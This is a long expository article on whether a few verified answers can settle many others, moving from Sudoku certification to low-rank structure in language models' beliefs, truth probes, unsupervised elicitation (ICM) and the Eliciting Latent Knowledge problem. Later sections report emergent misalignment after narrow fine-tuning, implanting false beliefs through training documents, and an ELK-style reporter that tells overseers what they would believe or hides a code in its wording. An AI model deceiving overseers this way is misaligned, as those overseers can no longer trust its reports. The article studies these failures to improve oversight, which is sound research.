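In two or more dimensions, the problem is NP-hard even if every known distance is 1 or 2, but it is easy if all the distances are known. *On Saxe's theorems about the complexity of the Distance Geometry Problem* (2026) notes that Saxe published only an extended summary and that many of the proofs are sketchy, even in a longer technical report.

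Checking uniqueness is hard too. *Globally linked pairs of vertices in generic frameworks* (2023) states that testing whether a particular arrangement is globally rigid is NP-hard, even on a line. For generic positions, however, the answer depends only on the graph, and there are fast tests on a line and in the plane. The loop has a second arrangement only because of a numerical coincidence. Generic positions have no such coincidences, so a generic loop has only one arrangement apart from shifts and reflections. Knowing that the arrangement is unique still doesn't tell us which rods point left.

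*On Uniquely Registrable Networks* (2019) explains that the randomized test for higher dimensions is always right when it answers "yes", but wrongly answers "no" for a globally rigid graph with probability below one half. The chance that ten independent runs all answer "no" for such a graph is therefore below one in 1,000.

### Completing and certifying 32,000 Sudokus

We can infer little about an ordinary 9 × 9 Sudoku from hardness results for growing grids. *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty* (Williams, 2026) therefore measured the work required for 32,000 puzzles with unique solutions, 500 for each number of clues from 17 to 80. A separate set of 64 harder puzzles had between 21 and 26 clues.

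The solver had two tasks for each puzzle. To *complete* the puzzle, it had to find the solution from the clues alone. To *certify* the puzzle, it was also given the solution, along with a constraint ruling that solution out, and had to prove that no other grid fits the clues. The certification runs started from scratch, so they don't include the work of finding the first solution.

Williams used integer programming, which describes a problem by linear inequalities and requires some of the unknowns to be whole numbers. The solver first allows fractions, which gives an easier *linear program*, and then improves its answer in steps called iterations. One description of Sudoku has 729 yes/no unknowns, such as "this cell contains a 4". Another has an unknown number from 1 to 9 in each cell and, for each pair of cells in the same row, column or block, a yes/no unknown (1 or 0) that records which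 cell has the larger number. If fractions are allowed, the second description hardly restricts the grid. Every blank could be a 5, because two equal cells satisfy both inequalities for their pair when the yes/no unknown is one half.

Two of the 17-clue puzzles show how much the description can matter. Both can be solved using only *singles*, steps in which a cell has only one possible digit or a digit has only one possible cell in a row, column or block. With the second description, certifying one puzzle took no linear-programming iterations, while the other took 16,367. The solver proved the first puzzle's solution unique during *presolve*, when it simplifies the problem before the main search. With presolve turned off, the same two puzzles took 16,681 and 26,353 iterations.

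Renaming the digits in another puzzle changed the number of iterations needed for certification from zero to as many as 15,563. But with the 729 yes/no unknowns, neither task needed any iterations for any of the 32,000 puzzles. These counts therefore measure how hard a puzzle is for a particular description and solver, not its inherent difficulty.

Certifying usually took more work than completing. With the second description, 1,962 puzzles needed iterations for at least one task, and certification needed more iterations than completion on 1,573 of them. Where both tasks needed iterations, the median ratio of certification to completion iterations was 1.64. Puzzles that were hard to complete were generally hard to certify too, but this pattern was weaker among the 64 harder puzzles, where the rank correlation between the two tasks was about 0.40 for the second description and 0.03 for the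 first.

### What a failed search is worth

Williams's solvers certified all 32,000 puzzles, each in less than ten seconds with the first description. About 93% of the puzzles (29,658) need no separate certification, because singles alone complete the grid. Every step is forced, so the list of steps proves that the solution is unique. For larger grids, one can also find and check such a list quickly, if one exists.

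Certification is also easy for "same" and "different" links, where we only have to check that each component has an anchor, and for parity checks, where we can solve the linear equations by elimination.

Without such a shortcut, a proof of uniqueness has to cover every alternative. A search proves uniqueness if it runs to the end without finding a second solution and the program is correct. A timeout doesn't prove uniqueness, and Williams never counts one as evidence for it. We also can't always wait for the search to finish. Eppstein and Zhang describe a method that counts all the solutions of a Sudoku, but the upper bound on its running time doubles with each blank cell. For a 17-clue puzzle, the doubling alone gives a factor of 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion, although ordinary solvers finish such puzzles quickly.

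An incomplete search can still provide evidence that a solution is unique if we know how likely the search is to find a second solution when there is one. If each independent run has at least a 1% chance of finding a second solution, 500 runs would all fail less than 1% of the time. But we rarely know that chance, and it can be close to zero. In the problem with the obvious all-true solution, a solver that tries "true" first will return that solution on every run, even if there are many others.

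## Whether a language model's beliefs have few dimensions

A *language model* is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word). People can check only a small share of the claims it makes, and those checks could settle the rest only if the model's beliefs had few degrees of freedom. "Belief" here means the answer a model gives about a claim, or the probability it assigns to the claim. A Sudoku comes with rules and the theorems about matrices assume low rank, but nothing guarantees that a model's beliefs have a similar structure.

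### The table that would need a low rank

A language model's beliefs can be arranged in a table with a row for each claim and a column for each context in which someone might ask about it, such as a different wording, a different role for the model to play or a further round of training. Each entry records how strongly the model favours "true" over "false". The columns could instead be different models, or possible world-views, meaning complete sets of consistent answers. In each case, low rank means that every column is a combination of the same few patterns.

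The correct answers can be treated as one more column. If that column is a mixture of the same r patterns, r well-chosen checks usually determine it, just as r probes determine a column of a generic matrix. With five patterns, five checks could be enough to determine which of 10,000 claims are true.

But the correct answers may add a pattern that is not in the model's answers. Suppose a model gives the same answer about each claim in every context, and 10% of its answers are wrong. All the columns are then identical, so the table has rank one, but nothing in it distinguishes the wrong answers from the right ones. So the model's answers must have low rank, and the correct answers must also be a mixture of the patterns in the table.

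Researchers have found low-dimensional structure in language models' output probabilities, internal activity and benchmark scores. None of these findings implies that checking a few of a model's claims can settle the rest.

### Output probabilities

Given a text, a language model computes a number called a *logit* for every possible next token, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, arranged logits in a matrix. Each row is an opening text, and each column combines a continuation with a possible next token. They used up to 10,000 openings and up to 10,000 continuations, and kept 50 likely tokens for each continuation.

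The i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α about 0.536 for OLMo-7b, an open model, and about 0.374 for an untrained version of the smaller OLMo-1b. The squares of the singular values have a finite sum only if α is larger than 1/2. When it is, a fixed number of patterns can approximate a matrix of any size to a given accuracy.

That fixed number can still be very large. If the law held exactly with α = 0.536, it would take about 4 × 10¹³ patterns to account for 90% of the sum of squares in matrices of every size. In a matrix with 10,000 rows, the 500 strongest patterns would account for about three-quarters.

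The structure is still strong enough to use for generating text. Golowich and colleagues wrote the row for one prompt as a mixture of the rows for unrelated prompts, then generated a continuation by mixing the model's outputs for those other prompts. The result was closer to the model's real output than those of several simpler methods, even when the other prompts were random tokens.

This structure is the closest of the three to what sparse checking needs. If the opening text sets the context and the continuation asks about a claim, the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" is an entry in the table of claims and contexts. An exact logit rank of d would therefore limit that table to rank at most d. But it would not guarantee that the correct answers are among the mixtures or that one fact predicts another.

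A model's logits can form a low-rank matrix even when learning one fact tells us nothing about the others, as with people's birthdays. Suppose we space the 365 days evenly around a circle and put each person at the angle of their birthday. Suppose we also set the logit for each day to a large number times the cosine of the angle between the person and the day, so the correct day always gets the highest logit. Since cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b, the matrix of logits, with a row for each person and a column for each day, has rank at most two, whatever the birthdays are.

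### Directions that track truth

A model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights chosen so that true statements score higher than false ones. The weights define a *truth direction*.

Such a direction gives each statement a score but doesn't link the scores of different statements. It also reflects only what the model has learned, so it won't correct a birthday the model has wrong. It could still save many checks if a probe trained on statements people can verify also worked on statements they can't.

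Researchers usually measure a probe by its *AUROC*, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on cases where the model had changed its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all of this data together worked on every kind, so a general direction exists, but labels from a few kinds of statement weren't enough to find it.

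How well a truth probe generalizes also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, these probes were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4, but up to layer 10 they classified nearly all true negated statements as false and nearly all false ones as true. In the middle layers they classified both kinds of statement well. Even there, a probe trained on counts over two cities scored 0.57 on the harder counts over five, although a probe trained on five-city counts reached 0.82.

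*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether published probes are simply picking up on wording by comparing them with classifiers that use only the words of a statement. When both were trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the probes scored 0.97 and the wording classifier 0.49, so wording can't explain the probes' success on that test. But when the training data contained only "larger than" statements and the test data only "smaller than" statements, the probes for two model sizes scored 0.07 and 0.55. A few labels can train a probe that works on a new topic, but only if they include the distinctions the probe will later need to make.

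### Benchmark scores and single questions

Benchmark scores are much closer to low rank. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, filling 23.3% of the table. Predictions of hidden scores were best at rank two, with a median error of 4.6 points. Scores on five well-chosen benchmarks predicted a model's other scores with a median error of 3.93 points.

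A score is an average, however. Two models that each get 80% on a test of 1,000 questions may miss the same 200 questions or have no mistakes in common. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, therefore looked at individual questions. They measured the number of dimensions by the *participation ratio* of the singular values σ,

(sum of σ²)² / (sum of σ⁴),

which equals k when k patterns are equally strong. For MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 14 subjects, the ratio was 1.1 for subject averages and 6.8 for the 12,257 questions. The strongest pattern explained only 36.4% of the variation between models on single questions. Yes/no data inflate the ratio, and a correction reduces 6.8 to about four, but the averages still hide most of the structure.

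Even if this matrix were exactly low rank, that would be of limited use for unverified claims. Each entry records whether a model's answer was right, so filling it in requires knowing the correct answer, and the row for a claim that nobody can check is empty.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Some of the best evidence for shared structure comes from *fine-tuning*, training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code also changed its answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, the model praised dictators and recommended crimes. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48.

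Nadaf looked for the shared component in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. The same answers produced different activations depending on whether the instructions described the speaker as reckless or careful, and these differences were similar across four unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7% of answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the shared component from the activations throughout training, the rate was 0.0%, while removing a random component of the same size made no difference. But removing the shared component also prevented the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate this narrow effect from the broader misalignment.

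Emergent misalignment seems to involve more than one trait. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice recommend harmful actions.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) recorded average activations while three models played hundreds of roles, and found that between 4 and 19 patterns explained 70% of the differences between roles. But in ordinary conversations, patterns of this kind explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. The rest probably depends largely on what the text is about.

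Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, built something close to a table of claims and contexts. They fine-tuned models on 85 tasks, one at a time, and measured how much worse each model became at predicting about 140,000 texts. Three patterns explained more than 69% of the variation. For a new task, they could measure the effect on 30 texts and estimate it for the others. Newer and more capable models needed more patterns, so the result may not hold for today's much stronger models. The table also records forgetting, so it doesn't show which claims are true.

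### Edits that don't reach their consequences

If a model's beliefs were tightly linked, changing one would change others. For example, if someone edited a model to place a company's head office in Lyon instead of Milan, the model should then answer France when asked which country the office is in.

Roi Cohen and colleagues created RippleEdits, a benchmark for such *ripple effects*. *SUIT* (2025) uses it to test three editing methods on 100 edits. The edited models got between 19% and 26% of the logical consequences right, and all three methods scored zero on one of the two tests that combine an edited fact with another fact. Two of the methods scored 100% when the question used another name for the subject, so the edits themselves had clearly worked. In a newer test, *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli and Kouagou, 2026) found a gap of up to 24% between edited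 facts and facts that follow from them.

Some of this failure comes from the editing methods. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) describes a method that stores an edit in several layers so that it is still available for the second step of a two-step question. This raised accuracy on such questions by 15.5 percentage points, from about 16% to 32%, but most answers were still wrong.

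The links between true claims hold whether or not a model's answers are consistent with them. Someone who verifies that the head office is in Lyon can deduce that it is in France. But they can't assume that the model will give France as the country, or that correcting its answer about the city will correct its answer about the country.

### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

Training on documents works better than direct editing. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that treat it as true, mixed with ordinary web pages. A model taught that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F used that temperature in code for a smart oven, and its estimates of bakeries' maintenance budgets also changed. Most of the implanted beliefs survived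 a debate with another model.

This is evidence that a belief can spread to related questions, but the training material supplied some of the connections, because each set of documents was based on a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, including its implications. Belief in the least plausible facts was also fragile and could depend on the context. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

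A model's stated answer can also differ from its internal state. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on false versions of 12 news facts, one at a time. Every resulting model stated the false version, but a truth probe often still favoured the true one. The more strongly the probe favoured the true version, the more misaligned the model's answers to unrelated questions were. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another, although a fact about Pluto did not fit the pattern. For 11 of the 12 facts, the model was less misaligned when the training data described a world in which the false version was true.

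So a single isolated fact can affect a shared trait, but noticing the trait wouldn't tell us which fact had changed.

Rewording a question can change a model's answer even without new training. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, rephrased questions from four benchmarks for 13 models. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but the share of questions that a model got right in one wording and wrong in another reached more than 23%. Some answers improved while others got worse. This suggests a more complicated change than making every answer a little worse, which would add only one pattern to the table.

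Some newer models are more consistent, at least on moral questions. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five model families on ten pairs of rephrased scenarios, and each family gave the same verdict on at least nine pairs. Ten pairs are too few to rule out a substantial rate of disagreement. As the rank-one example shows, we couldn't tell even from perfect consistency which answers are true.

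### Facts that nothing else predicts

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala distinguished *systematic* facts, which follow from rules, from *arbitrary* ones, which a model can learn only by encountering them. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives as an example of a systematic fact that 2.345754 is less than 8.754, and of an arbitrary one that *The Shining* was published in 1977. A model can work out the inequality without having seen it before, but no rule determines the novel's publication year.

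Birthdays are arbitrary in this sense. Checking the birthdays of 999 people still leaves 365 possibilities for the thousandth, unless that person has a twin on the list. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats birthdays as random and independent, with 364 wrong answers for each person. It derives a lower limit on a model's error rate from the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

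In a table of people and days, each row has a single 1, in the column for that person's birthday. Like the matrix with one nonzero entry, such a row has to be checked directly. High incoherence is the formal sign of this problem. Checking for consistency rarely catches a wrong birthday, because the error seldom contradicts the model's other outputs.

Knowing more facts doesn't change this. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) notes that random facts have no reusable structure, so a model has to memorize them. It proves that if a model stores only a limited amount of information per fact and still recognizes a fixed share of the true facts, it must also accept some false claims, even when true facts are very rare among the possible claims.

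### Shared traits and isolated facts

A model's answers may have a shared part, which depends on a few traits, and a separate part for each claim. This would explain the evidence on both sides. Fine-tuning experiments mostly reveal the shared part. Answers about birthdays depend almost entirely on the separate part, and failed edits suggest that even logically related facts can be partly separate inside a model.

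A small sample can reveal a trait that affects many of a model's answers. If each answer independently has a 6% chance of being misaligned, 50 answers have about a 95% chance of including at least one misaligned answer. But if the only error among 10,000 claims is a wrong birthday, checking 50 claims at random has only a 0.5% chance of finding it.

The number of checks needed to settle every claim depends mainly on how many claims are isolated. Suppose that 6,000 of 10,000 claims are mixtures of five known patterns and the other 4,000 are isolated. Five well-chosen checks could settle the first group, but the whole list would take 4,005 checks. The list resembles a random graph with one giant component and many isolated nodes. Nobody knows the real proportions for a language model, and they probably differ between subjects.

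### How to measure the effective rank

None of these studies measures whether a few correct answers determine the others. An experiment that did so could have four steps:

1. Choose several thousand claims with known answers, including both systematic and arbitrary facts from many subjects.
2. Ask one model about every claim in several hundred contexts, and repeat some questions to measure random variation.
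3. Compare the table's singular values with those of shuffled tables, and count the patterns that are stronger than chance would produce.
4. Reveal the correct answers to k claims, use the table to predict the others, and see how the error falls as k increases.

The number of contexts limits the result because a table's rank can't exceed its number of columns. The MMLU-Pro table covers only 47 models, so its rank would be at most 47 even if all 12,257 questions were unrelated. The comparison with shuffled tables is needed because noise can look like extra dimensions. For one coding benchmark, Sha and Zhao found a participation ratio of 29, but only eight or nine patterns stood out from chance.

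The participation ratio can also make a table look simpler than it is. If one pattern accounts for half the variation and 50 others share the rest equally, the ratio is only 3.9. Sha and Zhao also subtract each question's average before calculating the ratio, which makes sense for comparing models. In a table of one model's beliefs, this would remove any belief that stays the same in every context, including consistent mistakes.

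The fourth step avoids both problems because it tests the predictions directly. The predictions should be compared with the model's most common answer to each claim, because the checks have helped only if the predictions are more accurate than that answer. The experiment should also hide whole subjects at a time, because the claims people can't check may differ systematically from those they can. If the error fell from 20% to 8% with the first ten correct answers and then barely fell further, about ten patterns would explain most of the mistakes that checking can correct indirectly. Correcting the remaining 8% would require either new kinds of context that reveal more patterns or a separate check for each claim.

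## Fixing a model's answers from a few verified ones

Suppose people can verify 50 of a language model's 10,000 answers. They could use those 50 as anchors, add rules that relate the claims, and let a program choose the other 9,950 answers so that everything fits. The result is certain to be right if five premises hold:

1. The true answers satisfy every constraint.
2. Every anchor is right.
3. Constraints connect every other answer to an anchor.
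4. No rival set of answers fits the constraints and the anchors. More anchors can rule out some rivals, but not one that agrees with the truth on everything people can check.
5. The search finds a set of answers that fits.

If the constraints and anchors are correct and only one completion satisfies them, that completion is the true one, and a successful search must find it. A well-made Sudoku meets all these conditions. With a language model, any of them can fail, and uniqueness already fails for arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

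### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried an extreme version of this idea with no anchors at all. Their algorithm, *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), labels each statement in a list true or false. It looks for the labels that fit together best according to a *pretrained* model, which has learned only to predict text. The score of a set of labels is

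U = α × P − I.

P is the *mutual predictability* of the labels. To compute it, ICM hides each label in turn, shows the model all the other labelled statements, and takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the hidden label. P is the sum of these logarithms. I counts the pairs of labels that break a simple rule, such as "two different answers to the same question can't both be true". The weight α usually starts at 50.

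A list of 2,560 statements has 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible sets of labels, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few statements, typically eight.
2. Pick a statement and give it the label that the model finds most probable, given the other labels.
3. If this breaks a rule, try the permitted labels for the two statements involved and keep the combination with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score by d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and gradually falls.

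The search repeats the last three steps and can return to a statement it has already labelled, so it can correct early mistakes.

Wen and colleagues then used the labels to train or prompt Llama models and tested them on new statements:

| Task | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem right? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
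| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's labels) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

On the blog posts, human annotators were right only 60% of the time, although their labels were perfectly consistent.

The method also worked on a larger scale. Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons between replies, and used those labels to train a *reward model*, which scores replies. They used this model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

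They also built a task that ICM should fail. In each pair of poems, the "better" one was whichever mentioned the sun, but they gave the model no information about this preference. ICM did no better than guessing.

### What the logical rules contribute

When ICM compares two replies, A and B, it labels two statements, "A is better" and "B is better". Under the rule, they can't both be true. If there are no ties, exactly one is true, so each pair has two possible labelings. The rule doesn't connect different pairs, so M pairs form M components and have 2^M labelings. For 1,000 pairs that is about 10³⁰¹, and singling out one labeling by logic alone would require 1,000 anchors, one per pair.

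The choice among them therefore depends almost entirely on mutual predictability. Wen and colleagues give an example in which the model judges whether honesty is more harmless than lying, and whether correct code is more harmless than code that cheats its tests. The rule allows four labelings. Two of them apply the same standard to both pairs, favouring either honesty and correct code or lying and cheating. The model can predict the labels from one another more easily in these two than in the mixed labelings, which in effect links the pairs. It also assigns a higher probability to the first labeling than to its reverse, and this takes the place of an anchor.

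The rule is still useful because labels that are all the same are also predictable. Without the rule, ICM nearly always gave every statement about helpful replies the same label. This rarely happened on the misconceptions task, where removing the rule made the results only moderately worse.

Unlike the rules of Sudoku, the links between pairs are the model's own associations. Using them as constraints therefore requires a much stronger assumption, that the labels most predictable to the model are the right ones. This assumption largely held for the blog posts but not for the poems.

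*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of ICM matter most. Showing the model a few examples with random labels recovered 53–93% of the gain from showing it many examples with correct labels. A simple method that repeatedly used the model's own predictions as the next examples and enforced the logical rules recovered 83–100%. This method may increase mutual predictability indirectly, since each new label depends on earlier ones. But the success of random labels suggests that much of the gain on these tasks came from showing the model what the task was.

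They also found that the rule for the misconceptions task used the answer key. It required two answers to the same question to have the same label whenever they did in the key. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the key gives London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg the same label. A model that is sure of one city's label can then infer the other three. The rule is correct, but only someone who knows the answers could have written it, so the 90.9% may be too high.

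The search can also fail. When Shrivastava and colleagues reran ICM on the helpfulness task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before ICM had labelled all 256 statements. They had confirmed their settings with Wen and colleagues, and other researchers told them of similar problems. Someone without correct labels wouldn't know when to stop the search. Fifty randomly chosen anchors would usually reveal a fall this large, even if they were too few to repair the labels.

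### Coherence as regularization

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory of how a few correct labels and a model's estimate of which answers fit together can support each other. A learner that only has to match the known labels can give any answer elsewhere. *Regularization* limits this freedom by penalizing complicated solutions. Qiu and colleagues penalize sets of answers with low *coherence*, χ, the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole set. A set with probability 1/1,024 has a coherence of −10, and describing it takes ten bits.

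Suppose we check N randomly chosen answers. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of right answers among all the claims differs from the share among the checked ones by at most

√((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / (2N)).

This holds for every possible set of answers at once, so we may use the checks to choose among them.

The guarantee requires many checks. If a model gives each of 10,000 answers a probability of 99.3%, given the earlier ones, the whole set takes about 100 bits to encode. Estimating the set's accuracy to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 10,300 checks, which is more than the number of answers. Even a set that takes only ten bits needs about 1,290. If we fix the answers before checking any, ordinary sampling theory requires only 185 checks, regardless of how coherent the answers are. The guarantee requires more because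 it lets us use the same checks both to choose the answers and to measure their accuracy.

The theorem also assumes that the checked claims are a random sample of all the claims. If people can check only the easier ones, the theorem gives no guarantee about the rest.

Another theorem shows that, among penalties of this kind, the one based on the model closest to the true distribution of answers gives the best guaranteed accuracy in very unlucky cases. Qiu and colleagues caution that this doesn't make it the best method in practice, and they haven't compared it directly with other kinds of regularization.

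The most coherent answers can also be wrong most of the time. In an example from the paper, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% are split equally among four combinations, which pair mustard or something else on burgers with ketchup or something else on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers but is wrong for 70% of people. Learning that someone puts mustard on burgers rules out mayonnaise on their fries but leaves ketchup and "something else" equally likely.

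Searching longer for coherence can reduce accuracy. In an experiment with a small Llama model on maths problems, accuracy started at about 25%. It averaged 46% in the best round of each run but had fallen to 36% by the last of 40 rounds. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether a model's knowledge and the available labels are enough to determine a unique best set of answers.

### Correcting four labels

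Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, added anchors to ICM. They used it to infer how most people in a country answer survey questions, then tried to improve the results for Britain, Indonesia and Nigeria, where it had done worst. In each quarter of a country's questions, they found the label ICM was least certain about and replaced it with the correct one. They then ran ICM again with these four labels fixed. The table shows the accuracy on new questions, compared with two other ways of choosing the four labels:

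| Four labels chosen by | Britain | Indonesia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM's uncertainty | 76% | 61% | 70% |
| Active learning | 72% | 54% | 37% |
| Random choice | 61% | 54% | 42% |

After ICM received verified labels for its least certain examples, accuracy rose in all three countries and the coherence score fell. The search had therefore found labels that were more coherent but less accurate than the corrected ones, and four anchors were enough to move the search away from them.

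This is the most direct evidence that a few verified answers can improve many others, but it comes from three countries and a single random seed. Accuracy in the other countries didn't change significantly. The method also works only if ICM's wrong labels tend to have low confidence, since it never checks wrong labels with high confidence.

### When another property is more obvious than truth

A model may sort statements consistently by something other than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built tests where this can happen in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In one, each maths question came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen one. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to one solution instead usually changed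 accuracy by less than five points.

Another test used public statements about politics, some true and some false. Even when the prompt asked about factual correctness, nearly every method gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. Logical rules don't prevent this, because if a claim leans left and its opposite leans right, labelling every left-leaning statement "true" never labels both of them "true".

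Canavan and colleagues also required the labels on the hard statements to be consistent and supplied correct labels for easy ones, which compared two numbers. This helped only sometimes. Number comparisons have no political leaning, so correct labels for them, however many there are, could fit with labeling the hard statements either by truth or by politics.

Anchors among the political statements would be much more useful. Truth and political leaning were unrelated in this data, so each random anchor has about a 50% chance of contradicting the political labeling, and ten anchors have only about a 0.1% chance of all agreeing with it. Ten would therefore almost certainly be enough to detect that the labels were wrong, although correcting them might take many more.

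The methods were also overconfident. On a mixture of maths solutions and political value judgments, they assigned about as much confidence to the value judgments, which have no agreed right answer, as to the maths. Someone who used this confidence to decide what to check could easily choose the wrong claims.

### A rival that agrees on everything people can check

Some rival solutions would pass every available check. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video would also look good if someone stole the diamond and tampered with the camera.

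To predict the video correctly, the system has to account for the tampering, so its internal state should contain information about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a part that uses this state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train the reporter only on cases they understand, and hope that it also answers truthfully in the others.

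In the terms of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the hope is that the reporter will be a *direct translator*, which puts the system's own knowledge into human terms. It could instead be a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would conclude from the video. The two would answer as follows:

| What happens | Can people tell? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | "It's there" | "It's there" |
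| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | No | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

The cases where the two reporters differ form an unavoidable set. People can't check any of those cases, so no available anchor is in the set. A million more labels from clear cases would fit both reporters equally well, just as the observed blocks of a matrix can't reveal a pattern that appears only in the missing block.

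Checking for contradictions doesn't help either, because the human simulator's answers are consistent with each other even when they're false. Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If a hidden theft fools the people who label the training data, the human simulator's answer matches their label and the direct translator's doesn't, so training favours the simulator.

### Replies and their counterexamples

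The Alignment Research Center, a research organization, held a contest for solutions to this problem and received 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* groups most of them by strategy and gives a counterexample to each:

- **Reward answers that depend on what really happens.** A human simulator gives the same answer for two identical videos, even if the diamond is safe in only one. But a dishonest reporter could vary its answers by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers.
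- **Reward answers that help another AI system.** True answers should help a second system to predict events. But the reporter could hide a code in its wording, or in its answers to questions that people are unsure about. Consistency rules make this harder, but they leave some details free, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.
- **Penalize sudden changes.** Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera a little faster each time. The human simulator's answer changes abruptly once the screen is too fast to see, while the truth hardly changes. But if the system stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" is a small internal change with a large effect on the truth, so a direct translator could change abruptly too.

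These counterexamples show how the strategies could fail, not how a real system would probably behave. Christiano and colleagues reject any strategy that fails in a plausible case, however unlikely. They also find it plausible that training on easy questions would produce a truthful reporter, since translating information the system already has may be the most natural way to answer.

Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on number comparisons and used it to distinguish safe computer commands from malicious ones. Its AUROC was 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an eight-billion-parameter one. A probe trained on easy labels can therefore work on a very different task, but success on one task or model doesn't guarantee success on another.

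Another approach is to try to extend what people can check. Extra cameras might catch a theft that the first one missed, and testers could stage hidden thefts so that they know the right answers. Each new kind of check rules out some human simulators, but not one that reports what people would believe if they had all the new cameras. Christiano and colleagues worry that a sufficiently capable system could defeat those cameras too.

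### When an anchor is wrong

Suppose "same" and "different" links connect a group of claims, and a single check is used to settle them all. If that check is wrong, it reverses every answer in the group. So if each check has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 5% chance that the whole group is wrong.

If we make three independent checks and follow the majority, the result is wrong only when at least two of them are, which has probability

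3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or about 0.7%. With five checks it is about 0.1%. We can check different claims, because the links turn each result into a vote on the same choice between two solutions.

Extra checks are most valuable in large components. In the earlier random graph with 10,000 claims and a mean degree of 3, checking one claim in each component takes about 542 checks. An average of 500 answers are then wrong, mainly because there is a 5% chance that all of the roughly 9,400 answers in the giant component are wrong. Two more checks in that component reduce the average to about 98.

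Repeating a check helps much less when people share a misconception. If a shared mistake accounts for four of the five percentage points of error, the majority of three is still wrong about 4% of the time. Checks that are barely better than guessing also have to be repeated many times. When annotators are right 60% of the time, as on the blog posts, it takes about 65 independent opinions for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

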